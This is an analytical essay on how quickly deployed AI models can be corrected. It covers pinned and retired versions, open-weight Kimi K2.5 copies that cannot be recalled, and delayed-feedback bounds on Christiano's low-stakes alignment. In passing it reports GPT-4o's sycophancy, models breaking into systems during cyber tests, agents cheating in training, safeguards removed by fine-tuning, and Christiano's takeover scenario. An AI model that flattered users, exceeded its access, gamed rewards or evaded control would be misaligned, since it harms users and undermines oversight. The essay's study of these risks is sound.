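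Recent models typically overlap with their successors for about a year. Because developers release new versions every two or three months, customers can fall several versions behind. Five newer Opus models will have come out by the time Opus 4.5 retires. If the retailer used GPT-5 until GPT-5's last day, it would make 393 million refund decisions after GPT-5.1 came out, compared with 30 million in the earlier example of a 30-day retraining delay. At 15,000 avoidable mistakes a day, that would add up to about 5.9 million.

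A model can remain available after its developer's shutdown date. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so the same weights can stay in use there after Anthropic's date. Microsoft also has its own retirement schedule. Google Cloud sets a stable model's retirement date only after the next stable version is released, and closes the old model to new customers a month before retiring it.

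### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, returns and leaves again

Most people who use ChatGPT cannot pin a model version. They can choose only from the models OpenAI offers, and OpenAI can replace those in a day, as it did with GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5, and GPT-4o starts disappearing from ChatGPT |
| 8 August 2025 | Sam Altman says GPT-4o will return for Plus subscribers |
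| 12 August 2025 | GPT-4o is back for all paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | The chatgpt-4o-latest alias ends in the API |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o ends in business customers' custom chatbots |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date for the last dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API |

OpenAI gave no notice in August 2025. The older models vanished from a consumer account as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing GPT-4o chats opened in the new model (Willison, 2025). Users complained loudly, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Ticong (2025) in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman relented within a day, and called the abrupt removal "a mistake", according to the newsletter *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*. He announced the model's full return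 on Tuesday 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). VentureBeat reported that he also promised "plenty of notice" if the model were ever removed again.

He eventually gave 15 days' notice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, but it didn't specify which users it was counting. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. If the percentage referred to ChatGPT's weekly users, of whom there were over 900 million that February, the number would be about 900,000.

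The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because only paying users had it in their menu. If we assume that one user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

OpenAI said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some users objected partly to the correction itself. Fortune found that they blamed the newer models' extra guardrails, which OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship some people had formed with GPT-4o.

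According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself evidence of a fault, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This goes too far as a general rule, since people also protest when a company discontinues a good product. Still, the people who stay longest on an old version aren't a random sample of its users. If the fault is flattery, they probably include many of the people who like being flattered, and perhaps some of those it harms most.

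GPT-4o spent 185 days in ChatGPT after its return, even though OpenAI had already released a much less sycophantic model. Its dated snapshots are scheduled to shut down in the API 335 days after it left ChatGPT. OpenAI announced that date on 14 October 2026, only three months ahead, although its policy is to give six months' notice for generally available models unless there are safety or compliance concerns. It hasn't given a reason, and safety seems unlikely because the same announcement covered GPT-4.1 and two smaller models.

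### GPT-5.5 and the cost of moving

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 in much the same way. It launched the model in April 2026 and announced that ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex would stop offering it from 14 October. Developers could keep using it through the API, as Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explains. Codex users who signed in with a subscription would therefore lose GPT-5.5, while those who paid through the API could keep it.

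In mid-November OpenAI still had no shutdown date for GPT-5.5 in the API. If OpenAI keeps to six months' notice, the model will run there until at least mid-May 2027, more than ten months after GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded it.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026) compared the change to a forced relocation. Part of its complaint was that newer models tend to use more reasoning tokens, so a customer who has to move may pay more for the same job. Google has also warned customers that Gemini 4 Carbon can use more reasoning tokens than Argon on complex tasks, which makes replies slower and more expensive.

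A developer on Google's forum had the same worry about Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, he wrote that his company had chosen the model for its price and was about to launch an application with it when he learned that Google would discontinue it in two months. He feared having to pay many times more. Someone replied that he didn't need the expensive Pro model, but he would still have had to test his application again.

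Such customers resist a change because it costs them money and may give them nothing they need in return, not because they are attached to a model's personality. A fault that appears once in 100,000 requests might never have affected them, while a price rise affects every request.

### Faults that customers can work around

A customer who stays on a pinned version can still correct some of its faults, depending largely on whether something outside the model can detect the mistake. If the refund system sometimes approves more than $20, the shop can set its payment program to block larger refunds. If the model gives customers an out-of-date returns policy, the shop can put the current one in the system prompt. Once the staff know about the false claims of broken zips, they can have a person check every claim that mentions a zip.

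The developer can do the same for everyone at once, for example by putting a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks in front of every version it serves, old or new.

Flattery is much harder to fix this way because no particular word or action identifies it. The same praise may be deserved in one conversation and harmful in another. OpenAI's edit to ChatGPT's system prompt only partly fixed GPT-4o's flattery, and such edits don't affect businesses that write their own prompts.

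Poor judgement has the same problem. If the refund system too readily accepts well-written stories, the shop can add rules for zips, buttons and shoes, but fraudsters can always invent a new story. The lasting remedy is a model that judges stories better, which means new weights. Faults nobody has found yet also need new weights, because nobody can write rules for them.

Fine-tuning has let some customers alter the weights themselves, but OpenAI is ending it for self-service customers. It stopped accepting new ones in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will retire along with the versions they came from. After that, most of OpenAI's customers will depend on its releases for any correction to the weights.

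### Withdrawing a pinned version

A pinned version runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. The developer can stop serving it at any time, and so decides how long the overlap lasts.

OpenAI's notice periods have an exception for safety and compliance concerns, and it has sometimes retired models at short notice. According to OpenAI's list, it announced on 20 March 2023 that four Codex models, an early family of coding models, would shut down three days later. One of them appears again on the list with a shutdown date in January 2024, so the withdrawal may not have been complete.

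Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 without giving 60 days' notice. It has since restored the model and returned to the usual schedule, and it doesn't expect to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027.

A model's retirement date usually seems to depend on cost and popularity. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and OpenAI said retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use. Neither company appears to schedule a version's retirement earlier because it has a known fault. Opus 4.7 was one of the models that broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic still doesn't expect to retire it before 16 April 2027, 260 days after disclosing the break-ins. Ordinary customers may never see that behaviour, though, and Anthropic's schedule allows it to withdraw the model sooner.

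Every model version has known faults, so a company can't withdraw every faulty one. It has to decide which faults are bad enough to justify breaking its customers' software. It could reasonably keep the normal notice period for small faults and publish a much shorter one for serious faults that filters can't catch. OpenAI's exception allows this but doesn't specify which faults count as serious.

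Once Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail. Google instead sends the requests to a newer model, so customers get the corrected weights without doing anything. But they ran their tests on the old model, and the switch can also bring technical changes. For example, the move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash changed how the model calls outside functions.

For the refund shop, a failed request would stop refunds until someone updated the software, while an automatic switch would let an untested model decide them. Failed requests are probably better when a wrong decision costs more than a delay. A shop that refunds $20 at a time might prefer the switch, but a bank that uses a model to approve transfers should probably prefer that requests fail.

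Retirement can also be temporary, as it was for GPT-4o in 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models has downsides, including that researchers can no longer study them. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. If it does, the models will return with their old faults unless Anthropic adds newer safeguards.

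## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the files, run them on their own or rented computers, alter them and pass them on. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a better version, but it can't change the copies people already have, shut them down or see how people use them. Here, a decision means one reply or tool call by any copy of the model, whoever runs it.

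*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. Within days, OpenAI reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it could not recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped distributing the files, which would have made the model harder to get, but existing copies would still have worked.

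### How Kimi K2.5 spread

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. It promoted the model for agents and for tasks from coding to essay writing, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Gets More Into Agents With New Model* (2026). The model's weights fill dozens of files, each nearly 10 gigabytes.

Moonshot made its first corrections two days later. According to the notes in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it removed the default system prompt, which "might cause confusion to users and unexpected behaviours", and replaced a wrong marker in the template that formats conversations. A company that serves its own model can make such changes for every customer at once. If the refund shop had downloaded K2.5 on the first day and run it on its own computers, it would have kept the old prompt until someone on its staff read the notes and downloaded the new files.

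Other companies soon offered K2.5 on their own servers. SiliconFlow's *關於Kimi-K2.5* gives the model's date as 30 January and lists prices of $0.55 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. DeepInfra also hosts the model. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* offers a trial under NVIDIA's terms and states that the company neither owns nor developed the model. If Moonshot added a filter to its own service, requests sent to these companies would not pass through it.

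Moonshot gives customers a tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, for checking that these hosts have set the model up correctly. FriendliAI (2026), another host, reprints instructions that mention it. Customers can use the tool to detect a bad setup, but only the host can fix it.

Volunteers and small companies have also converted K2.5 into formats that suit other hardware. MLX Community's *Kimi-K2.5*, for Apple computers, had about 169,000 downloads in a month, and Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5 GGUF* is for people who run models locally. At least four other accounts on Hugging Face have posted copies, including Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). If Moonshot deleted its own files, those copies would remain until Hugging Face removed them, and neither company could delete copies on private computers.

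### A base model that Cursor did not mention

K2.5 also became the starting point for other models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Cursor chose it as the base for its coding agent after comparing several models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. Cursor released the retrained model as Composer 2 on 19 March, 51 days after Moonshot published K2.5's weights.

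Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Moonshot. Within hours, a developer found an internal model name beginning "kimi-k2p5" in the data Cursor's service returned, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission "a miss". Moonshot was pleased that Cursor had used its model and said a commercial agreement through the hosting company Fireworks covered the use.

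The episode did no harm, but it shows how a fault could spread further than the warning about it. If Moonshot had announced in early March that K2.5 sometimes wrote code with a particular security hole, a programmer using Composer 2 would have had no reason to think the notice applied to them. Cursor's extra training might or might not have fixed the problem, and only Cursor could easily have checked.

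Cursor used Moonshot's January weights again for Composer 2.5 in May. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor said that 85% of the computing budget went to extra training and reinforcement learning. Unlike Moonshot, Cursor can withdraw or retrain Composer because it runs the model on servers it controls. It retrained an earlier version several times a day.

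### Downloads of older versions

By late May 2026 Moonshot had released K2.6. People carried on downloading the versions that came before it.

| Version, oldest first | Downloads shown earlier | Downloads shown in late May |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Instruct | 96,300 (by late January) | 823,000 |
| K2-Instruct-0905 | 20,800 (by late January) | 1.38 million |
| K2-Thinking | 220,000 (by late January) | 156,000 |
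| K2.5 | 5.35 million (end of April) | 1.87 million |
| K2.6 | No figure | 1.79 million |

The three oldest figures come from *Kimi-K2* (2025), a Moonshot AI list on Hugging Face that dates from between mid-November 2025 and the end of January. The April figure comes from another Moonshot AI list there, *Kimi K2.5*, and the May figures come from a longer list by the company. The lists don't label the numbers, but they are probably downloads over the previous month, which Hugging Face shows for individual models. They can't be running totals, because the number for K2.5 fell.

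K2.6 accounted for only about 30% of the downloads in the last column, though it may not have been available for the whole month. K2-Instruct-0905 had 66 times as many downloads in late May as in the earlier list, even though Moonshot had replaced that version at least twice. A few automated systems that download the files every time they start could produce most of such a jump, and it seems unlikely that thousands of companies adopted the model after its successors came out. Downloads can also understate use, since a host can download K2.5 once and answer millions of requests with it.

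Moonshot AI was still offering the K2.5 files for download in late August, after it published a much larger successor, K3. Taking them down would at least have reduced the number of new users, but customers who depend on an old version would object, for the same reasons they pin versions of closed models.

Old copies of an open-weight model have no retirement date. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a faulty version to make 10,000 decisions a day. The publisher releases a corrected version, and 90% of the companies switch within a month. The other 100 together still make a million decisions a day with the faulty version, or 730 million over two years. The developer of a closed model could stop its use by shutting that version down.

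A newer version isn't necessarily safer, either. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in these tests, and that it was better at them than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for cyberattacks in June. The institutes did not compare K3 with K2.5, but a user who upgraded from K2.5 to K3 may have gained a model that is better at cyberattacks and no more likely to refuse them.

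### Safety tools that users can switch off

Companies that serve closed models rely heavily on filters and monitors outside the model. Developers can publish similar tools with open weights. Casper and colleagues, writing in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in March, call these tools valuable but "trivial" for users to disable, because users run the whole system themselves and can leave the filter out.

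Once developers release a model's weights, they can't make most of the quick corrections they make to closed models. OpenAI's edit to ChatGPT's system prompt and Anthropic's limit on which web addresses an agent may open both worked because the companies ran the software. An open-weight publisher can recommend the same changes, and a responsible business may adopt them, but someone who wants to misuse the model won't.

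The publisher also can't watch for misuse. A company with an API can check who its customers are, search their requests for signs of abuse and close accounts. Nobody has an equivalent view of what people do with downloaded weights. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare break-in, even with its own records to search. Discovery would probably take longer for an open model, because its publisher has no such records and may hear of a fault only if a user reports it.

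The remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves and come mostly from training a model to refuse certain requests. Further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues report that methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models, or for making their safeguards harder to remove, usually fail within dozens of steps of further training. The best have lasted several hundred steps in independent tests, although the inventors of such methods often claim thousands.

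Safety training seems to mostly hide a model's abilities without removing them. The model gets its knowledge from pre-training text, and later training tends to make a small change that controls when the model uses that knowledge. The knowledge is still there if someone alters that control.

People do alter open models this way. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of language models that users have trained specifically to disable safeguards, and report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Within weeks of K2.5's release, a user asked on Moonshot AI's discussion board for the model whether someone could make a version without its refusals.

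### Building safety in before release

If safety training only hides dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to prevent the model from acquiring it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological weapons from the pre-training data. It measured what the model knew with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but overlaps with what an attacker would need to know.

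Their filter worked in two stages because a careful reading of every document would cost too much:

1. A simple program searched each document for words on a list drawn from 24,453 relevant papers. About 91.6% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the rest and decided which were really about the dangerous subject.

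The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips and used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pre-training data. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

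O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some on the filtered data and some on the original. The filtered models did much worse than the others on the biology questions but about as well on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing subject, the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, more than ten times as much as models with the usual safeguards could withstand.

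This is the most encouraging result for open models, because nobody has to keep the safeguard switched on. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool. A second safeguard helped with that, but further training removed it. The tested models were also about 150 times smaller than K2.5. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filtering.

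Other attempts have done less well. OpenAI researchers found that filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues conclude that its success depends on how a developer carries it out. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and poorly for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need almost the same skills. Even the 10,000 steps of training are a modest barrier, since they may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker might find it harder to obtain suitable text to train on.

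Developers also have to filter training data before anyone uses the model, so filtering helps only with dangers they have already thought of. GPT-4o's flattery came from the rewards in post-training, so filtering out biology papers would not have affected it. The same goes for an agent that breaks into a website while looking up a statistic. If Moonshot discovered a tendency like that in K2.5 today, it could filter the data for K4, but the copies of K2.5 that people already have would still have the tendency.

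*International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update published in November 2025, also found filtering promising but called the available protections for open models immature overall.

### What outsiders can repair

Open weights help with correction because researchers can study a model without the developer's permission, and more people examining it should find its faults sooner. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier system possible.

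K2.5's discussion board gives some support for this. By late August, its posts were numbered up to 131. Many of the visible ones added test scores, but users also reported that the model didn't follow the required format for tool calls, and the hosting company Baseten reported an inconsistency in the model's settings. Others wrote fixes and offered them to Moonshot. The listed fixes changed the software and settings around the model, and people who had already downloaded K2.5 would have to download the fixes too.

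Outsiders are more limited when the fault is in the weights. They can measure it, but its cause is hard to find without the training code and data, and the European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists no code for K2.5. They can still train the model further to reduce the fault and publish an improved copy. Users then have to hear about it, trust whoever made it and decide to switch.

A business that runs an open model can also train it on its own records. The refund shop could collect the false claims about broken zips, have its staff mark the right answers, and retrain its own copy every week. If it rented a closed model, those records would normally stay out of the developer's training data. So the shop could come closer to Christiano's online training with an open model than with a closed one. Few businesses could afford to do this with a model that has a trillion weights. Cursor, which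 did it with K2.5, had more than $2 billion in annual revenue, according to Financial Express. Smaller models are much cheaper to train.

Hosts can also patch their own copies. If researchers found that K2.5 sometimes leaked private data, NVIDIA or DeepInfra could filter its output within hours or replace it with K2.6, just as OpenAI could with a closed model. This would work well for ordinary faults, because most customers want the problem fixed, but poorly against deliberate misuse, because a fraudster can move to a host without the filter or run the model privately. A licence gives the publisher some influence over the big hosts. K3's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot could in principle use such an agreement to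 require a patch, though only from companies that care about breaking the agreement.

People who download weights are also safe from unwanted withdrawals. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, a month after the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). Nobody could have withdrawn K3 in this way once its weights were public. This protects criminals who use the model as well as businesses that could otherwise lose a refund system overnight.

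### The lag behind closed models

Open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, according to estimates cited by Casper and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* puts the gap at less than a year and shrinking. If a new danger appears first in closed models, governments and companies have that long to prepare before it appears in an open model, which nobody can withdraw.

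The tests of K3 show how much warning this can give. UK AISI and CAISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. On a separate test with 41 real weaknesses in web browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

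The simulated network was small and had no active defenders, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run company. Four closed models had already completed the attack, so people who defend real networks had some warning. They could fix weaknesses, which would protect them from every later model, open or closed.

The lag between closed and open models gives much less warning of faults specific to one model. The wrong marker in K2.5's template and its trouble with tool calls were unrelated to what Claude or GPT could do six months earlier. A closed model's history of flattery might suggest testing an open one for it, but the publisher still has to do the testing before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing before release how dangerous the model became when trained for harm.

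A publisher can gain extra warning time by releasing a model in stages. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. During those 11 days it could still have patched, monitored or withdrawn the model. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot then released the weights. Eleven days would have been long enough to catch a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but too short to catch the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI took almost two months to find.

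Whether an old open model remains dangerous also depends on what else is available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. By that measure, a faulty K2.5 adds less risk each year as businesses move to better models and criminals find stronger ones. But the report warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and each new open release adds to the number of models that nobody can recall.

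## What the delay between corrections does to the stakes

Whether a deployment is low-stakes in Christiano's sense depends on ρk, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do and k is the number of decisions made before a correction. Both ρ and k vary greatly across the cases.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Correction lag | Decisions in the lag | Worst damage from one decision | What ended the problem |
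|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | 1.5 to 2 hours per training step | 25 to 33 million requests | A security hole, if the programmer accepts it | More training steps |
| Cursor Composer, 2026 | About 5 hours per checkpoint | Unpublished | A deleted database | Cursor changed the reward |
| Grok on X, 2025 | 16 hours | Unpublished | A hateful post in public | xAI switched the bot off and deleted old instructions |
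| GPT-4o, 2025 | 5 days | About 7 billion replies | Dangerous encouragement to someone in crisis | Rollback, then a better model 100 days later |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Up to 18 days | Unpublished | Theft of private data | Hugging Face stopped the attack and OpenAI withdrew the model |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed, 88 before the portal closed | Unpublished | Entry to a government system | Australia closed the portal |
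| Gemini 4 Neon, if only a successor fixes a fault | 63 to 128 days | 8 to 80 billion requests | Whatever the customer's tools allow | Hypothetical |
| GPT-5, for a customer who stayed on it | 393 days after GPT-5.1 | 393 million, at a million a day | Whatever the customer's tools allow | OpenAI's shutdown date |
| Kimi K2.5, downloaded copies | No limit | No limit | Whatever the user's tools allow | Each user has to replace the copy |

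The counts mix requests with replies, and those for GPT-4o and Neon are rough estimates.

Only Cursor fixed the problem by training on users' reactions, and for Composer, people first had to correct the reward. In most of the other cases, somebody withdrew a model, an update or a set of instructions, or cut off access to a target.

### How traffic enters the arithmetic

Let v be the number of decisions a day, L the lag in days and D the length of the deployment in days. Then k = vL and T = vD.

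The most that can go wrong before the first correction is ρk = ρvL, which grows in proportion to traffic. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Cursor was facing 10 to 100 times as much use of its models. To keep ρvL constant for Composer, Cursor would have had to cut its cycle from five hours to between 3 and 30 minutes. Heavier traffic would shorten the cycle a little, because Cursor would collect the billions of tokens it needs for each update sooner, but it would still have to test every checkpoint.

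Traffic can also rise without new customers. Infobae points out that a single automated program can use millions of tokens, and Google promotes Neon as a way to direct several Gemini 4 Hydrogen agents at once.

Christiano's bound on the total shortfall is ρk√T, up to a constant. Dividing it by T gives the average shortfall per decision:

ρk√T / T = ρvL / √(vD) = ρL√(v/D)

Quadrupling the traffic therefore doubles the average shortfall that the bound allows. Oddly, a busier shop with the same software and retraining schedule gets a worse guarantee per refund.

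For the large retailer, with a million refunds a day of up to $20 and a 30-day lag, the formula permits an average shortfall of about $31,400 per refund after a year. No refund can lose more than $20, so the bound gives no information. The bound falls below ρ only when T > k², or equivalently when D > vL². That takes 900 million days, or about 2.5 million years, for the retailer and about 246 years for the corner shop, with its 100 refunds a day.

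### A tighter bound for delayed feedback

Researchers in online learning have studied delays like this, partly because advertisers often have to choose more adverts before they learn whether someone clicked on an earlier one. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, build on a method published by Weinberger and Ordentlich in 2002, which replaces one learner with k copies that take turns. The first copy makes decision 1 and doesn't act again until decision k + 1, when the feedback on decision 1 has arrived. Each copy can therefore learn from its last decision before making another.

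Each copy makes T/k decisions. If a learner without delay falls short by at most ρ√n over n decisions, up to a constant, then the k copies together fall short by at most

k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT)

Dividing by T gives an average of ρ√(k/T), which equals ρ√(L/D) because traffic cancels out. The figures below for the two shops use a ρ of $20, a 30-day lag and a year of deployment.

| | Corner shop (100 refunds a day) | Large retailer (1 million a day) |
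|---|---|---|
| Most that can go wrong before the first correction, ρvL | $60,000 | $600 million |
| Average per refund, Christiano's bound | $314 | $31,400 |
| Average per refund, delayed-feedback bound | $5.73 | $5.73 |
| Total for the year, delayed-feedback bound | $209,000 | $2.1 billion |

The third row is the same for both shops because each has time for about 12 rounds of learning in a year, however many refunds it handles in each round. The retailer's total loss is still 10,000 times as large.

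Christiano's bound is correct but looser than necessary by a factor of √k, which is 1 in the case he works through and about 5,500 for the retailer. Unlike Christiano's, the tighter bound gives the same total whether the shop counts in refunds or in days.

Running 30 million copies of a language model is impractical, but a single learner can do about as well. Langford, Smola and Zinkevich (2009), in *Slow Learners are Fast*, analysed ordinary gradient descent in which every adjustment comes from a decision made τ steps earlier. They proved a bound proportional to √(τT), but only when T is at least τ², which the retailer would take 2.5 million years to reach. Later work removed this condition. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, credit Quanrud and Khashabi (2015) with a bound proportional to √(T + d), where d is the sum of all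 the delays. With a constant delay, d is roughly kT, so the bound is again about √(kT). Because the bound depends on the delays only through their sum, a company with irregular releases can use its average lag for L.

In the worst case, no method can do much better. Langford and colleagues imagine an opponent who sends the same problem repeatedly until the learner is about to respond, then switches to a new one. Fraudsters who invent a new trick every month would do this to the refund system. They note that real data can follow the same pattern without an opponent, since e-mails and search terms cluster around holidays and political events.

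The delay adds much less loss when conditions stay the same. Joulani and colleagues show that if requests are independent draws from an unchanging mix, the delay adds a fixed amount to the total loss instead of multiplying it. For the retailer, that would be a one-time loss of around $600 million, or $1.64 per refund when spread over a year. But Christiano's argument is about inputs that change, so the less favourable bound applies.

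Both bounds assume convex losses, so neither has been proved for neural networks. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits the loss into a part from learning and a part from drift, which is the change in the learner before the feedback arrives. Convexity limits how misleading old feedback can be. In a neural network, an adjustment that would have helped the old weights may harm the new ones, and the new model may even come from a separate pre-training run.

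The bounds also compare the learner with the single model that would have done best in hindsight, whereas Christiano's standard is an aligned model that can change over time. He expects similar methods to cover that case. The bounds also assume that feedback on every decision eventually arrives, but companies score only a sample and exclude most business traffic. The formula ρ√(L/D) is therefore best treated as a guide to how loss should change with L, D and ρ, and the dollar amounts are best treated as illustrations.

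### Do frozen weights break the assumption?

Kimi K2.5 is the clearest case that they do. A downloaded copy learns nothing from its decisions unless its user retrains it, so L is as long as the deployment and ρ√(L/D) is never better than ρ. Customers who stay on a pinned version are in the same position until the developer retires it.

Every model's weights are frozen between updates, for about two hours in Tab's case. Christiano allows any fixed delay, provided that ρk is small. If a spelling tool makes 100 million suggestions a year, and none can cost anyone more than a cent, its developer could retrain it annually with at most $1 million at risk. A bank agent that makes 10,000 transfers a day of up to $1 million each would put up to $10 billion at risk even if the bank retrained it every night.

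This reply is right about the weights but doesn't address the business traffic that developers leave out of training. For most business customers, the missing data seem a more serious departure from the assumption than the frozen weights.

### Does rollback satisfy it in practice?

Christiano wants bad behaviour to stop before it does irreversible harm, and a company can often stop it without further training. If OpenAI had left the flattering GPT-4o update in place until GPT-5 was ready, ChatGPT would have sent about 150 billion replies in that time. The rollback limited the number to about 7 billion. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week, and xAI shut down Grok within a day.

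In all three cases the company had recently changed something and could undo it. Rolling back doesn't help when the problem comes from a change in the world. If fraudsters discover the broken-zip trick in March, it will probably work on the January version too. Online training is meant to handle this situation.

Rollback also works only if people notice the fault and can still act. Christiano told Filan that delegation to AI may eventually become impossible to reverse. If AI systems do nearly all the cognitive work, people may have nobody comparable to give it to. And if the systems greatly outnumber people and work against them, the systems could take control of the means of replacing them. He also expects people to understand less and less of what is happening, so they may not know that anything needs reversing.

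Neither reason applied to ChatGPT in April 2025, because OpenAI had the earlier version ready and ran the servers. There are already small signs of the first reason, though. Businesses build software that breaks when a model disappears, and subscribers persuaded OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. Rollback is a good substitute for retraining when a recent update causes a visible fault in a model running on the company's own servers, but it is a poor substitute in most of the table's other cases.

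### Does small damage matter more than speed?

Lowering ρ is more effective overall than shortening the lag by the same proportion. Halving ρ halves every quantity in the table for the two shops. Halving the lag halves the amount at risk before the first correction, but it reduces the delayed-feedback average by only 29%, from $5.73 to $4.05. A company would have to cut the lag to a quarter of its length to halve that average.

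Tab and Composer support this reading, since most of the difference between them is in ρ. The Medicare break-in supports it more strongly, because the harm was done once the model was inside the portal, and retraining it an hour later would have been too late. The research agents behind the Hugging Face attack were in training when some of the warning signs appeared, and training made the cheating worse.

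GPT-4o is the difficult case because almost every flattering reply was harmless, and OpenAI could not have used permission settings to identify the ones going to people in crisis. A company can limit what an agent does to files and payments, but it can't limit what a person does after reading a reply in the same way.

Harm can also build up over many steps. Suppose that emptying the shop's bank account takes 100 steps, such as changing a contact address, adding a payee and raising a limit. Under Christiano's definition, the first 99 steps each do no harm, because U is calculated on the assumption that the system behaves well afterwards and never finishes the job. The last step loses the whole balance, so ρ equals that balance, even though the other 99 steps look trivial. An audit that averaged the harm over all the steps would find very little harm per step.

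Quick correction helps a great deal here. If the agent takes ten steps a day, the theft takes ten days. A developer with a five-hour cycle would have 48 chances to change the model in that time, while one that releases a model every 67 days would probably have none. Monitoring that stops the agent at step 40 would work equally well. Quick correction therefore matters more than low damage per decision when harm accumulates, and less when a single act does the harm.

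### Was the assumption only a way to isolate a subproblem?

Christiano's own post, which leaves catastrophes for separate work, supports this reading. The fact that OpenAI freezes its weights doesn't refute anything he claimed.

Some cases even suggest he chose a useful problem. GPT-4o's flattery and Composer's needless questions both came from faulty scores, so neither should have lasted if the objective had been good.

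The argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on a method that protects people only when the stakes are low, so a company making that argument would have to show that its own ρk was small and that it was training on the agent's decisions.

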